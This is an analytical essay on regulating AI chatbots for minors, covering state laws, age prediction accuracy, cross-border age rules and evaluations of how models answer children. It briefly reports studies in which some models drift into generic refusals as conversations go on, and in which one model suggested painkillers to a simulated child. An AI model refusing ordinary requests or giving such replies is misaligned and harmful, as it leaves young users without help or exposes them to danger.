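Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the vague wording of New York's law raises free-speech concerns under the First Amendment. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, similarly argued that the ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies in the June draft of Adam's Law was too vague to follow and invited censorship. Legislators replaced that term with excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context," which is clearer but still requires judgment.

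The California committee's staff reply that a chatbot has no speech rights of its own, so restricting it violates the First Amendment only if doing so also restricts a person's rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken when software makes choices that no human made. Developers don't choose each sentence a model produces, so on this view a rule about those sentences might not restrict anyone's expression. In 2025, a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defense in a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's death and let the case proceed. The parties later settled, so there was no authoritative ruling.

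This reply is less convincing when a company plans its model's answers in detail. The committee's analysis quotes legal scholars who think AI output may express people's own ideas if a small group has carefully shaped it. OpenAI could point to its Model Spec as evidence that it shapes output this way. Teenagers also have a right to receive information, and the committee's staff acknowledge that courts might extend this right to chatbot text.

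Rules against encouraging suicide are probably easier to defend than New York's rule on opinions. Still, New York's rule restricts the content of advice less than it first seems to, because it covers only replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinions. A chatbot can't tell a 17-year-old, "I prefer your second essay," but it can explain that the second essay has stronger evidence.

### Will minors lose access?

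The Business Council, a New York employers' group, warned in a May 2026 memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, that the bill would effectively ban minors from using increasingly essential tools. It argued that students from poorer families would lose the most because some use AI instead of a private tutor. The memo addressed an earlier draft. The final law dropped the ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" and lets only the attorney general enforce it, but it kept the draft's broad definition of a chatbot and its restrictions on opinions and memory.

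Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the New York Assembly, replied during debate that companies that can't make chatbots safe for children shouldn't offer them to children, according to Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors*. This argument is strong for chatbots that encourage self-harm but much weaker for a math tutor that says "I'm proud of you," which the Future of Privacy Forum thinks could count as flattery.

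Penalties could make even rare mistakes expensive in New York. The state's law covers design features that produce a banned reply "at any point" in a conversation, so a single bad reply may count as a violation. If minors in New York sent an assistant a million messages a day and one reply in 100,000 was flattering, there would be ten such replies a day. At the maximum penalty of $25,000 each, they would come to $250,000 a day if every one counted as a violation. The attorney general probably wouldn't pursue isolated flattering replies, but a cautious company might close teenagers' accounts anyway. In California, the same mistakes wouldn't necessarily break the law, because companies need only take reasonable measures against them.

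In California, the time limits are the main access problem. TechNet, an industry group, objected that they would apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork as well as to a child attached to a companion chatbot. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, argued that strict defaults help parents who can't keep up with every new control. That is a good reason to start with protection, but it doesn't explain why a 17-year-old whose parents are absent should be unable to get more time for homework.

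## How reliably can a system judge a user's age and act on it?

ChatGPT's teen version and most of the new state rules for minors depend on the company identifying which users are minors and the model then answering those users differently. Either step can fail while the other works.

### How ChatGPT predicts age

When a ChatGPT user doesn't give an age from 13 to 17 at signup, OpenAI relies on software that looks for signs that the user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists account age, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. A help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds general topics of conversation. All of this evidence is circumstantial, since someone who asks about algebra from a new account at four in the afternoon could be a 15-year-old or a parent.

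OpenAI's policy is to apply the teen settings when the software isn't confident about a user's age or lacks information. The company conceded in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that even the most advanced systems "will sometimes struggle to predict age". It defended the default by ranking teen safety above privacy and freedom.

A prediction can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT for a year may be moved to the teen version. The account stays active, and OpenAI sends an email and a prompt to verify the user's age. The user can appeal through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a birth date or an age estimate. Once the check confirms the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the teen settings and stops predicting that user's age. Adults who don't want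 to send a selfie or a document can keep using the teen version, and they may stay there until the software changes its estimate.

### What is known about its errors

Neither of OpenAI's explanations gives an error rate. When the teen version launched in August 2026, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that nobody outside the company knew how well OpenAI detected teenagers who gave a false age.

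The only figure for how often OpenAI's age-prediction software mistakes minors for adults comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says the report found that the software had "at times" classified about 12% of minors as adults, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* repeats the 12% without "at times". Together, the two numbers imply about 12 million misclassified minors a week, but fewer should get the adult version, because teenagers who give their real age get the teen version whatever the software predicts. OpenAI may also have improved the software since.

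No comparable figure exists for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults, some of them paying subscribers, whom ChatGPT had put in the teen version. One wrote that they would cancel their subscription rather than send a selfie. These complaints show that the error happens but not how often, since adults whom the software classifies correctly have no reason to post about it.

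The most direct test is in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which rated the product an unacceptable risk. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote as young teenagers for seven days, both during and after school hours. They sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework in more than 160 chats. Eventually they said that they were 13, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

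ChatGPT's replies did reflect the stated age, but the separate software that assigns accounts to tiers hadn't acted on it. Fowler (2026), who works with the same testing team, quotes one reply in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." Common Sense Media warns that a parent who saw such a reply could wrongly conclude that the teen protections were on.

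OpenAI's policy is to apply the teen settings when information is incomplete, and a week-old account from someone who talks about middle school is surely such a case. The result suggests that a stated age of 19 strongly influences which settings are applied in practice. However, a handful of accounts can't establish a miss rate, and the software might have caught them after a month.

One sentence may not be enough reason to reclassify an account as a teen's, because "I'm 13" could be a line in a story, a parent asking on a child's behalf, or a younger brother borrowing the laptop. The assistant could still follow the teen rules for the rest of that conversation without changing the account, and an adult who was writing fiction would lose very little.

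### Estimating age from a face

When a user appeals an age estimate by submitting a selfie, the result can be just another estimate. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of six programs that estimate age from photographs. On visa photos, the best program was off by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best one in the agency's 2014 test. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's, for reasons the agency couldn't identify, and they varied with image quality and region of birth. A company that relies on selfies could therefore ask some groups for documents more often than others.

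That average covers all ages, and teenagers' ages are generally easier to estimate than those of older adults. Yoti, a British company that sells such software, has reported an average error of well under two years for 13- to 17-year-olds in its own tests. The table compares the effects of average errors of 1.5 and 3 years near ages 16 and 18. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low.

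| Exact age | Wrong side of 18 (1.5-year error) | Wrong side of 18 (3-year error) | Wrong band out of three (1.5-year error) | Wrong band out of three (3-year error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13½ | 1% | 12% | 9% | 25% |
| 15½ | 9% | 25% | 40% | 45% |
| 17½ | 40% | 45% | 61% | 79% |
| 20½ | 9% | 25% | 9% | 25% |

The three bands are under 16, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. With a single cutoff at 18, a program with the smaller error places most 15-year-olds correctly. With a second cutoff at 16, it misplaces about four in ten people aged 15½. It also misplaces most people aged 17½, because the middle band is only two years wide and an error in either direction can put them outside it. A company that wants to treat 16-year-olds differently from 15-year-olds will have to rely mostly on documents or on what users or their parents say.

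Shops that sell alcohol ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25, and a selfie check can use the same rule. With an average error of 3 years, only about 2% of people aged 17½ would pass as 25, but 88% of people aged 20½ would have to show a document even though they are adults.

### A worked example with 1,000 users

A low error rate can still produce many wrong decisions. In a hypothetical service with 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, software that identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would miss 10 minors and flag 45 adults.

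| | Flagged as minors | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Adults | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A third of the flagged users are adults, even though the software correctly classifies 95% of adults. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a small share of them is a large group. The 10 missed minors make up about 1.2% of the users who aren't flagged.

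If most minors are honest about their age, adults make up a larger share of the people the software flags. Suppose 70 of the 100 minors give their real age and 30 claim to be adults. The software then only has to judge the remaining 930 accounts. At the same error rates, it catches 27 of the 30 minors and still flags 45 adults, so 62.5% of the people it flags are adults. Minors who lie about their age may also behave more like adults in other ways, which would make them harder to catch.

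OpenAI can catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it will then also flag more adults. A company that publishes only the share of minors it catches doesn't give outsiders enough to judge its system, because flagging every account would catch 100% of minors. Outsiders also need to know the share of adults it wrongly flags.

### The right default depends on the function

The formula for setting a fair age line also applies when a user's age is uncertain. Let p now be the chance that a user is a minor, H the harm of giving a minor the adult answer, and C the loss from giving an adult the teen answer. The teen rule is better when p exceeds C / (C + H). In the invented service, p is about 67% for flagged users and 1.2% for the rest. The comparisons of H and C below are also invented.

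| Function | How harm compares with cost | Apply the teen rule if p exceeds | Resulting default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a crisis line to a worrying chat | C is close to zero | Almost 0% | Everyone gets the crisis line |
| Withholding health facts | H is zero, because the facts don't harm minors | 100%, so never | Everyone gets the facts |
| Refusing a calorie target for a strict diet | H = 9C | 10% | Only flagged users get the teen rule |
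| Refusing sexual roleplay | H = 999C | 0.1% | Everyone gets the teen rule until a stronger check shows they are adults |

The age prediction changes only the diet default. The other three are the same for flagged and unflagged users, so the company can apply them without guessing anyone's age. For roleplay, even a 1.2% chance that the user is a minor is too high under these assumptions, and software that catches 90% of minors isn't good enough.

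OpenAI uses a single age prediction to control a whole package of settings. Treating users as teens when in doubt is sensible for roleplay but a poor policy for anything that minors should get as well. Separate cutoffs for each function would be more accurate, but users would find it harder to understand why one restriction applied to them and another didn't.

### Do models act on age once they know it?

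Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested this for younger children with KIDBench, a set of 500 questions that a 7- to 11-year-old might ask. They put the questions to 13 models in three ways. In the first, nothing suggested that the user was a child. In the second, the wording suggested it, for example by mentioning a school friend's drawing. In the third, the researchers included an instruction that the user was aged 7 to 11. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored each reply from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, suitable language and emotional support.

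Without a cue, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Hints raised scores by 0.89 points on average, about half as much as stating the age, which raised them by 1.67 points and brought every model above 3.8. A model that can't tell it is talking to a child has good reason to answer as it would an adult, so the low scores without a cue aren't really failures. The gap between hints and a stated age is more useful, because it shows that models can adapt to a child but often don't when they have to infer that they are talking to one.

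Some mistakes have little to do with age. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 replies to children whom a parent or another relative might be harming. About a quarter recommended talking to a parent or family member without checking that this person was safe, and only 31% clearly suggested turning to an adult outside the situation.

Reply quality also tended to fall over the course of a conversation in 100 scenarios where a model playing a child asked five questions in a row. Stating the child's age raised scores throughout but didn't significantly slow the decline. Weaker models, including the large Llama-3.3-70B, declined most, while the stronger ones were fairly stable. Scores fell mainly because replies turned into generic refusals and lost their warmth. Harmful content didn't generally increase.

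The scores warrant caution because a model assigned them and nobody had calibrated them against those of human experts. The scoring evidently failed to capture something that people noticed. Qwen-3.6-27B averaged 4.98 out of 5 when it had the user's age, but when three people compared its replies with those of a model that the researchers had trained for children, each preferred the trained model in at least 53 of 90 cases.

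### Simulated children of different ages

An earlier study, *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025), had a language model play children aged 6 to 8, 9 to 11, 12 to 14 and 15 to 17 in conversations with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The four models' average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was lowest with the youngest group (0.715) and highest with the 9- to 11-year-olds (0.797). The paper reports this as an 11.5% drop, but the drop from the higher score is 10.3%.

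In one conversation, a simulated young child with a stomachache wanted to hide it from her mother and asked what medicine would make it "stop forever". DeepSeek's model suggested common painkillers and antacids, while GPT-5 told her to tell a grown-up.

Murali and colleagues say that their simulated users don't replicate real children. They made the younger simulated users write shorter messages, use simpler words and respond more randomly. Lower scores with the youngest group could therefore mean that models handle erratic messages badly, whatever the sender's age. The role-play was also uneven. In one published sample, the simulated 15- to 17-year-old is supposed to ask for help with fractions but replies as if he were the one being asked. All four models are now more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

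### How much does knowing the user add?

SaplingGuard, the filter that builds a profile of a teenager and rewrites risky requests, offers a way to separate what a system knows about the user from how closely it follows the conversation. Tan and colleagues tested it on 276 three-turn conversations. The share of harmful replies rose from 9.65% on the first turn to 23.23% on the third without the filter, but fell from 6.24% to 5.17% with it. The researchers wrote each conversation to begin innocently and become riskier, so the rise without the filter doesn't show that models' safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

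They then removed parts of the filter while keeping the same underlying model, Llama-3.1-70B:

| Version | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| No filter | 18.4% |
| Full filter | 5.3% |
| Without the user profile | 6.6% |
| Without the step that assesses risk | 9.4% |

Without the user's profile, which included their age, the filter still achieved about 90% of the reduction. The profile mattered more by the third turn, when removing it raised the rate of harmful replies from 3.9% to 7.6%. Still, explicitly checking what could go wrong in a conversation mattered more than knowing about the user, which favors running such checks for everyone.

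A model scored these replies too. Human reviewers checked 10% of its scores and agreed with 98.8% of those, which makes the scoring more trustworthy than KIDBench's, but the conversations were still invented.

### OpenAI's own under-18 tests

OpenAI has begun to publish tests of this kind in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers six areas for users under 18: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, emotional reliance, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six, and improved most on eating disorders and on restricted goods and activities. OpenAI attributes the progress partly to building the teen rules into the model's training.

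The test cases come from difficult real conversations, so they may be more realistic than conversations with simulated children. OpenAI warns that because the cases are difficult, the scores don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use. The company also ran the tests with teen protections switched on, so they measure whether the model follows OpenAI's rules for a user it already treats as a minor. A 13-year-old registered as 19 wouldn't get those protections.

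A system can also follow its rules without suiting its replies to the user's age. Common Sense Media found no detectable difference between ChatGPT's replies to accounts registered as 13 and as 17. After the teen version launched, replies to identical mental health prompts became about half as long, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to nearly tenth. On prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, while the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. On the prompts about depression, the hotline share fell from 63% to 3%. Other changes to ChatGPT during those weeks may explain some of these differences.

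OpenAI could test age prediction and the teen rules together by sending the same requests from accounts that declare an age of 13, 17 or 25, and from accounts on which a 13-year-old claims to be 25. Comparing the replies would show what the teen rules add at each age, and how much of that protection a teenager loses when the age prediction is wrong.

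## How can one policy follow many countries' age lines without contradicting itself?

A company that knew every user's exact age would still have to work out what that age means legally in each country. For example, a 16-year-old can legally have a sexual relationship in Germany but not in California. A company whose assistant serves both places can resolve most of the apparent conflict by working out whom each law binds.

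### Three roles of a legal age

A legal age can create a duty for the operator, such as getting a parent's agreement before processing a child's data on the basis of consent. It can also be a fact for the assistant to report, such as the age at which someone can sign a lease. Finally, it can be evidence of what a society considers suitable for teenagers, but this evidence is weak because many legal ages were set long ago or came out of a political compromise. For example, Japan's age of sexual consent was 13 until 2023, but this is little evidence that Japanese parents in 2022 thought 13-year-olds were ready for sex.

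How a legal age limit applies depends on the conversation. Germany's digital age of consent creates a duty when a 15-year-old opens an account. The assistant should tell her about it if she asks whether she needs her mother's permission, but it is irrelevant if she asks how the contraceptive pill works.

Scholars of conflict of laws, the field that studies which country's law should govern a case with links to several, have long made the related point that two laws can differ without both having a reason to apply. In 1958, the American law professor Brainerd Currie wrote about a 19th-century case in which a married woman in Massachusetts had guaranteed a debt to sellers in Maine. Massachusetts law didn't let married women make such promises, but Maine law did. Currie argued that a court should work out what each law is for and whether the state has an interest in applying it to the people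 involved. If the woman had lived in Maine and the sellers in Massachusetts, Massachusetts would have had no married woman of its own to protect, so the conflict would have been false.

The differing consent ages in Germany and California usually create the same kind of false conflict. California has no interest in a relationship between two teenagers in Berlin, and neither consent law regulates what a chatbot may write.

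A true conflict arises when the operator can't obey two laws at once for the same user. One law might require it to tell a parent about self-harm while another forbids it from disclosing a minor's health data. Choosing a higher age can't solve this. Currie thought a court facing a true conflict should apply its own state's law, but a company subject to both laws doesn't have that option. It may have to change or withdraw the feature that triggers both laws.

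### Why a low age of consent doesn't loosen the roleplay rule

Without contradicting itself, an assistant can tell a 16-year-old in Berlin that Germany's age of sexual consent is 14 and, in its next message, decline to play her boyfriend. The first reply describes German criminal law on sex with teenagers. The second follows from a company's decision about its product, which rests on a value judgment about sexual content and a precaution against reliance on a simulated partner, and both reasons apply regardless of the user's country.

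Consent laws are also written for human partners, and they often include safeguards against partners with more power, such as Germany's rule on abuse of authority or Japan's close-in-age limit. A chatbot is available all night, and its owner may earn more if the user becomes attached, so it is unlike the schoolmate that close-in-age exceptions are meant to cover. German law also treats sexual material separately from sex, and generally makes it a crime to supply pornography to anyone under 18.

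If a low age of consent could loosen the rule, strict sex laws would also have to tighten it. Some countries punish sex outside marriage at any age, so by the same reasoning an assistant there would have to refuse romantic fiction to unmarried 30-year-olds.

A 17-year-old in Germany might still object that a foreign company forbids her an imaginary romance when her country allows her a real one. This objection has some force against the ban on nonsexual romance, because the evidence for that ban is thin. A company persuaded by it could lower the minimum age for nonsexual romance to 16, but it should then do so in every country, because German law is no evidence that German teenagers rely less on simulated partners than others do. The law does give the assistant a good reason to talk frankly with her about relationships and contraception.

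### Five possible designs

The company could apply the strictest law everywhere. It would not need to know where users are, and this approach works well for protections that barely burden them, such as a reminder that the chatbot is an AI. For more burdensome rules, the approach lets one legislature decide for the whole world. If each of 150 countries independently had a 2% chance of passing an unusually harsh restriction on some topic, the chance that at least one had done so would be about 95%.

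In 2021, for example, Hungary prohibited showing or promoting homosexuality and gender change in media content that people under 18 could access, according to B.T.'s *Ungarsk regering vil rulle anti-LGBTQ+-lov tilbage efter EU-dom* (2026). If a company had read this as covering chatbots and applied it worldwide, a 16-year-old girl in Tokyo could not have asked whether it is normal to be attracted to other girls. Similarly, if one country barred minors from contraceptive advice, applying its rule worldwide would deny that advice to minors everywhere.

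"Strictest" is also ambiguous when a law restricts more than content. New York's limits on using old health information are stricter about privacy than California's, but they can prevent a chatbot from remembering a child's allergy.

If an assistant followed only the law where the user is, Hungary's rule would apply only in Hungary. But many countries have no chatbot law for minors, and the assistant would treat the absence of a law as permission. A 13-year-old could then get sexual roleplay in one country but not in a nearby one. Teenagers would also have a strong reason to fake their location.

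A company that applied its home law everywhere, because its lawyers know it best, could misinform users and would breach foreign laws that bind it. For example, a Californian company could tell a 16-year-old in Berlin that her relationship is illegal, though it is legal where she lives. Applying home law has worked better between countries with common minimum standards. The EU's 2000 directive on electronic commerce broadly lets an online service follow the rules of the member state where it is established, but other member states may still intervene to protect minors.

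OpenAI's teen rules come closest to one worldwide line at 18. A single line works well for roleplay because the reasons for the rule are the same everywhere. But when the company puts everything behind that line, a 17-year-old loses harmless information along with the roleplay. A single line also can't satisfy laws that use other ages, such as Germany's digital age of consent or California's rule that parents must be able to block a chatbot for a child under 16. OpenAI has asked European lawmakers to harmonize their rules for young users. Harmonized rules would mean fewer exceptions in Europe, but not elsewhere.

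The remaining design sets a worldwide line for each function and lets local law tighten it. The line L for a function in a given place is then the higher of two ages:

L = max(B, D)

For each function, the policy applies the company's own minimum age or the local legal minimum, whichever is higher. If a company sets its minimum at 18 for ordering alcohol through a grocery assistant, the age line is 18 in Germany, 20 in Japan and 21 in California. German shops can sell beer to 16-year-olds, but that doesn't require the company to offer them the service. Explaining contraception has no age line in any of the three places because neither the company nor local law sets a minimum.

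This design has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide why each function needs an age line, and the company needs to know roughly where the user is. Because local law can tighten the rules but not loosen them, the assistant may also grow stricter over the years. Limiting each restriction to the place that requires it, and removing it when the law lapses, slows this process.

Legal scholars also worry that applying different countries' laws to different parts of one case, a practice they call dépeçage, can produce a result that none of those countries would have chosen. For example, a country might let 14-year-olds consent to treatment and, as part of the same reform, guarantee that their parents won't find out. A company that told teenagers they could consent but sent their parents alerts about the treatment would undermine the reform. Companies should therefore record the rules that accompany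 a legal age along with the age itself.

### Tests of coherence

A set of age lines is coherent if it passes four tests:

- Users don't lose permissions as they get older.
- Functions that the company restricts for the same reason have the same age line.
- Crossing a border changes only what local law requires, including what the assistant reports about the law.
- Every line has a stated reason.

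Parental controls can make a policy fail the first test. In California, a 13-year-old whose parent lifts the two-hour daily limit will be able to use the assistant for longer than a 17-year-old whose parents never link an account. This difference passes only if the 17-year-old would get at least as much time with the same parental permission. Even then, the company should look for another way to help the 17-year-old.

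The second test can reveal rules based on a label instead of a danger. Suppose a company bars its assistant from playing a 16-year-old's girlfriend because he might become dependent, but lets it play a "best friend" who says she was lonely while he was away. That reason applies to both characters, so the company can set different ages for them only if it has a further reason, such as evidence that romance creates stronger attachment.

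Local law sometimes forces a company to fail the second test. If a country banned advice to minors on contraception but not on acne drugs, the assistant would have to treat two similar subjects differently there. Withholding advice on acne drugs as well would restore consistency but make teenagers worse off for no benefit. The company should record the exception as a legal one and keep the rest of its policy unchanged.

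The stated reason for an age line should be specific enough that people can argue with it. A researcher can tell what evidence would count against "We don't play romantic partners for minors, as a precaution against dependence," but not what would count against "For your safety." OpenAI commits in its *Model Spec* (2025) to telling users about the important rules behind its models' behavior, and that commitment could cover age lines too.

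A policy can pass all of these tests and still be bad. For example, an assistant could pass them while refusing to tell minors anything about health and giving dependence on software as the reason. The company also has to weigh the harm of permitting each function against the harm of restricting it, as in the earlier calculation of where a fair line goes.

### Four users, five requests

The table applies the function-based design to three 16-year-olds and an 18-year-old. The contract is an ordinary agreement with another company, such as a gym membership. The legal entries are simplified.

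| Request | 16, Germany | 16, Japan | 16, California | 18, Alabama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How contraception works and how to get it | Full facts; a doctor judges whether the patient understands the treatment | Full facts; no general age in statute, so check the clinic's policy | Full facts; can consent to contraceptive care without a parent | Full facts; can consent to care |
| The law on dating | Sex is generally legal from 14, but exploitation and abuse of authority are crimes | The Penal Code sets 16; local ordinances also restrict adults' sexual conduct with under-18s | Dating is legal; sex under 18 is generally an offense, even between two 16-year-olds | Can consent, but school staff can't have sex with a student this age; a partner under 16 may make it a crime |
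| A paid contract | Usually needs a parent's approval, except for purchases paid in full from pocket money | Can usually cancel if no parent agreed, but not after tricking the seller about their age | Can usually cancel before turning 18 or soon afterward | Can't cancel because of age, though still a legal minor until 19 |
| An extreme diet | Ask why; give ordinary nutrition advice, no calorie target | Same as Germany | Same as Germany | Ask why; can give a moderate target if there is no sign of an eating disorder |
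| Romantic roleplay | No; can discuss relationships or help with a love story | Same as Germany | Same as Germany | Same options as other adults, after an age check |

Alabama's age of majority doesn't change any reply in the last column. The state has removed the main effect of that age on an 18-year-old's contracts and sets a lower age for medical care. The company's reasons for the diet and roleplay rules don't depend on the age of majority. A company that used the local age of majority for everything would treat this user as a child for another year without protecting her from anything specific.

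The contract row would work differently if a German teenager bought a subscription to the assistant itself. The company would then be the other party to the contract, so the teenager's age would affect whether the company could enforce the sale, as well as what the assistant says about the law.

If the 16-year-old from Germany flies to Los Angeles, the assistant gives her different legal information about dating and contracts. From July 2027, Adam's Law will also set a default limit on how long she can use the assistant there. The explanation of how contraception works, the diet advice and the answer about roleplay stay the same, so the policy passes the border test.

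### When the assistant doesn't know where the user is

Users seldom mention their country, and models often base their answers on one country's rules anyway. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts about laws and public services that didn't name a country. They ran each prompt in English and Chinese under three sets of instructions, and people labeled all 2,520 replies by the country whose rules the reply was based on.

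All seven models Wang and Suresh tested were more likely to assume American rules when the prompt was in English and Chinese rules when it was in Chinese. With no added instructions, the American models assumed American rules in 29.2% of replies to English prompts and Chinese rules in 42.9% of replies to Chinese prompts. Most of the other replies compared several countries or stayed general. When the models were told to give only one answer, 74.5% of English replies assumed American rules and 53.3% of Chinese replies assumed Chinese rules.

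Guessing a user's country from their language could be dangerous in questions about dating. An assistant might tell a 16-year-old who lives in Los Angeles but writes in Chinese that the age of consent is 14, as it is in China, when it is 18 where she lives. The audit didn't include consent laws, and its prompts were short phrases such as "Legal protections against discrimination", so it can't show how often this error happens. Real users may also give more clues about where they live. But the audit is still strong evidence against using language to decide which place's laws apply.

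Wang and Suresh recommend that an assistant ask for the user's location or state which place its answer covers. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how well models answer people seeking information, uses a similar scoring rule. When the user's location is unknown, a reply fails if it presents American institutions or laws as universal. It passes if it labels them as American or if its content is universal, as biology is. So an assistant can explain how the pill works before it knows where the user lives, but should ask before it explains who can get a prescription.

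A frightened teenager may not want to tell a chatbot where she is, and may stop replying if it asks too many questions. The assistant usually needs to know only the country, or the state in the United States. In a crisis, it shouldn't wait for an answer. It can tell the user to call the local emergency number or find someone nearby, then ask for the country so it can give the right helpline.

### Travel and VPNs

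Which jurisdiction's law applies depends on the question. If a 16-year-old from San Francisco spending a school year in Berlin asks whether she can legally have sex with her German boyfriend, German law normally applies there. If he visits her at home the next summer, California law normally applies. Some countries also prosecute their own citizens for certain sexual offenses against minors abroad, so an older traveler can't always rely on the local age of consent. The assistant should ask where the event will happen instead of relying on the phone's location.

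France's highest court faced a similar problem in 1861. Lizardi, a young Mexican, had bought jewelry in Paris and then tried to avoid paying by arguing that he was a minor. He was over 21, the age of majority in France, but under 25, the age in Mexico. The court made him pay because the seller had acted in good faith and could not be expected to know Mexican law. EU law has a similar rule for contracts between people in the same country.

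New York's new chatbot law is stricter about location. Under New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the company's knowledge affects whether a user counts as a minor, but not whether the user counts as being in New York. If a 16-year-old in Albany uses a VPN that makes her appear to be in Vermont, the law still applies because she is physically in New York. Prosecutors might not pursue a company that she deceived, but the text doesn't guarantee that.

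When signals of a user's location conflict, the company can use the same reasoning as for an uncertain age. If a local restriction barely inconveniences users elsewhere, the company can apply it even when the user is probably outside that area. If the restriction is more disruptive, such as New York's limit on memory, the company can ask the user where they are. For example, it could ask a user whose connection comes from Vermont but who mentions going to school in Albany.

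The function-based design also makes VPNs less of a problem. When the important protections are the same everywhere, a 15-year-old who pretends to be in another country still can't get sexual roleplay. If the roleplay rule followed local law, she could get around it by pretending to be in the most permissive country.

### Why legal ages belong in a table

An assistant can learn legal ages during training or look them up when it needs them. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) compared these approaches for German law. One test had 115 questions that depended on amendments made after the models' training data ended. A typical question was whether a tenant could use email to object to an eviction, which became possible in January 2025.

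The researchers had the models answer from training alone, with web search, or with a database that supplied only the version of each statute in force on the relevant date. Another model graded the answers, and a legal expert checked a sample of the grades and mostly agreed with them. The table shows the share of answers with a fully correct conclusion and the share that applied the right version of the law.

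| What the model could use | ChatGPT-5.1: conclusion | ChatGPT-5.1: version | Claude Sonnet 3.7: conclusion | Claude Sonnet 3.7: version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| Dated statutes | 83% | 73% | 83% | 71% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so even the 40% is no better than guessing. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer from training alone, so it was often confidently wrong. Claude declined 22 times, as the instructions allowed when information was insufficient, and this lowered its score. Newer models have learned newer laws, but they too will be out of date as soon as a legislature changes the law.

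Legal ages change often enough that a model's knowledge of them can be out of date. Japan approved the sale of emergency contraception without a prescription in 2025, with no minimum age. A model that had learned the earlier rule might send a 16-year-old to find a doctor on a Saturday night when a pharmacy could have helped her.

Dates matter for past events too. Someone in Japan who signed a contract at 19 in March 2022, just before the age of majority fell, may still be able to cancel it in December 2026 if no parent had agreed, but a 19-year-old who signs the same contract today can't. Prior and colleagues also tested questions about events governed by older versions of the law. Web search did worse on events from before late 2014 than on more recent ones, so it can't fully replace a table with dates.

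Each entry in the table should give the place, the subject, the age and its exceptions, whom the law binds, the dates when it applies, an official source and the date of the last check. Alabama's age of medical consent would need two entries, one giving 14 through September 30, 2025, and one giving 16 from October 1. With 250 countries and states and 10 subjects, the table would have 2,500 current entries. If 3% of them changed each year, the company would have to revise about 75 a year, or one or two a week. A small legal team could manage that, but retraining a model that often would be unrealistic.

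*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that changing a model's safety requirements normally means retraining and redeploying it. Some newer tools avoid this. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a safety classifier that reads a developer's written policy each time it checks a message, so the developer can change a rule by editing the text. Tests can follow the same rules. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, builds its cases from written rules, so its makers can edit a rule and generate new cases.

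A table can also make answers worse if nobody maintains it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes research in which outdated documents led models to abandon answers they had got right. Stating when the old information stopped applying helped larger models. The company also can't leave updates to software alone. In other research the paper cites, models asked to rewrite a statute matched the official text exactly only 50% of the time after a single amendment and 21% of the time after a chain of amendments. A lawyer should check each change, and the assistant should stop relying on an entry once its review date has passed. It can then explain the law in general terms and direct the user to an official source.

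Training should still teach the habits that don't depend on local law, such as refusing sexual roleplay with minors, taking signs of suicide seriously and asking for the user's location before stating a legal age. The assistant will then be just as careful with a 14-year-old if the table fails to load, though it will give less information about the law.

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec already separates fixed "root" rules from "system" rules, which the company can vary by product or by user characteristics, including age. Users and outside developers can't override either kind. The roleplay rule could stay a root rule, while the legal table supplies system rules and facts.

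### What to do about unjust laws

Some laws that bind an assistant will be bad for teenagers, but deciding which role a law plays limits the damage. If a country punishes same-sex relationships, a gay 17-year-old there needs to know about the danger, so the assistant should report the law accurately. It doesn't have to imply that the law is right or that anything is wrong with him. The law also doesn't by itself require a company to withhold information from him, record his orientation or tell his parents.

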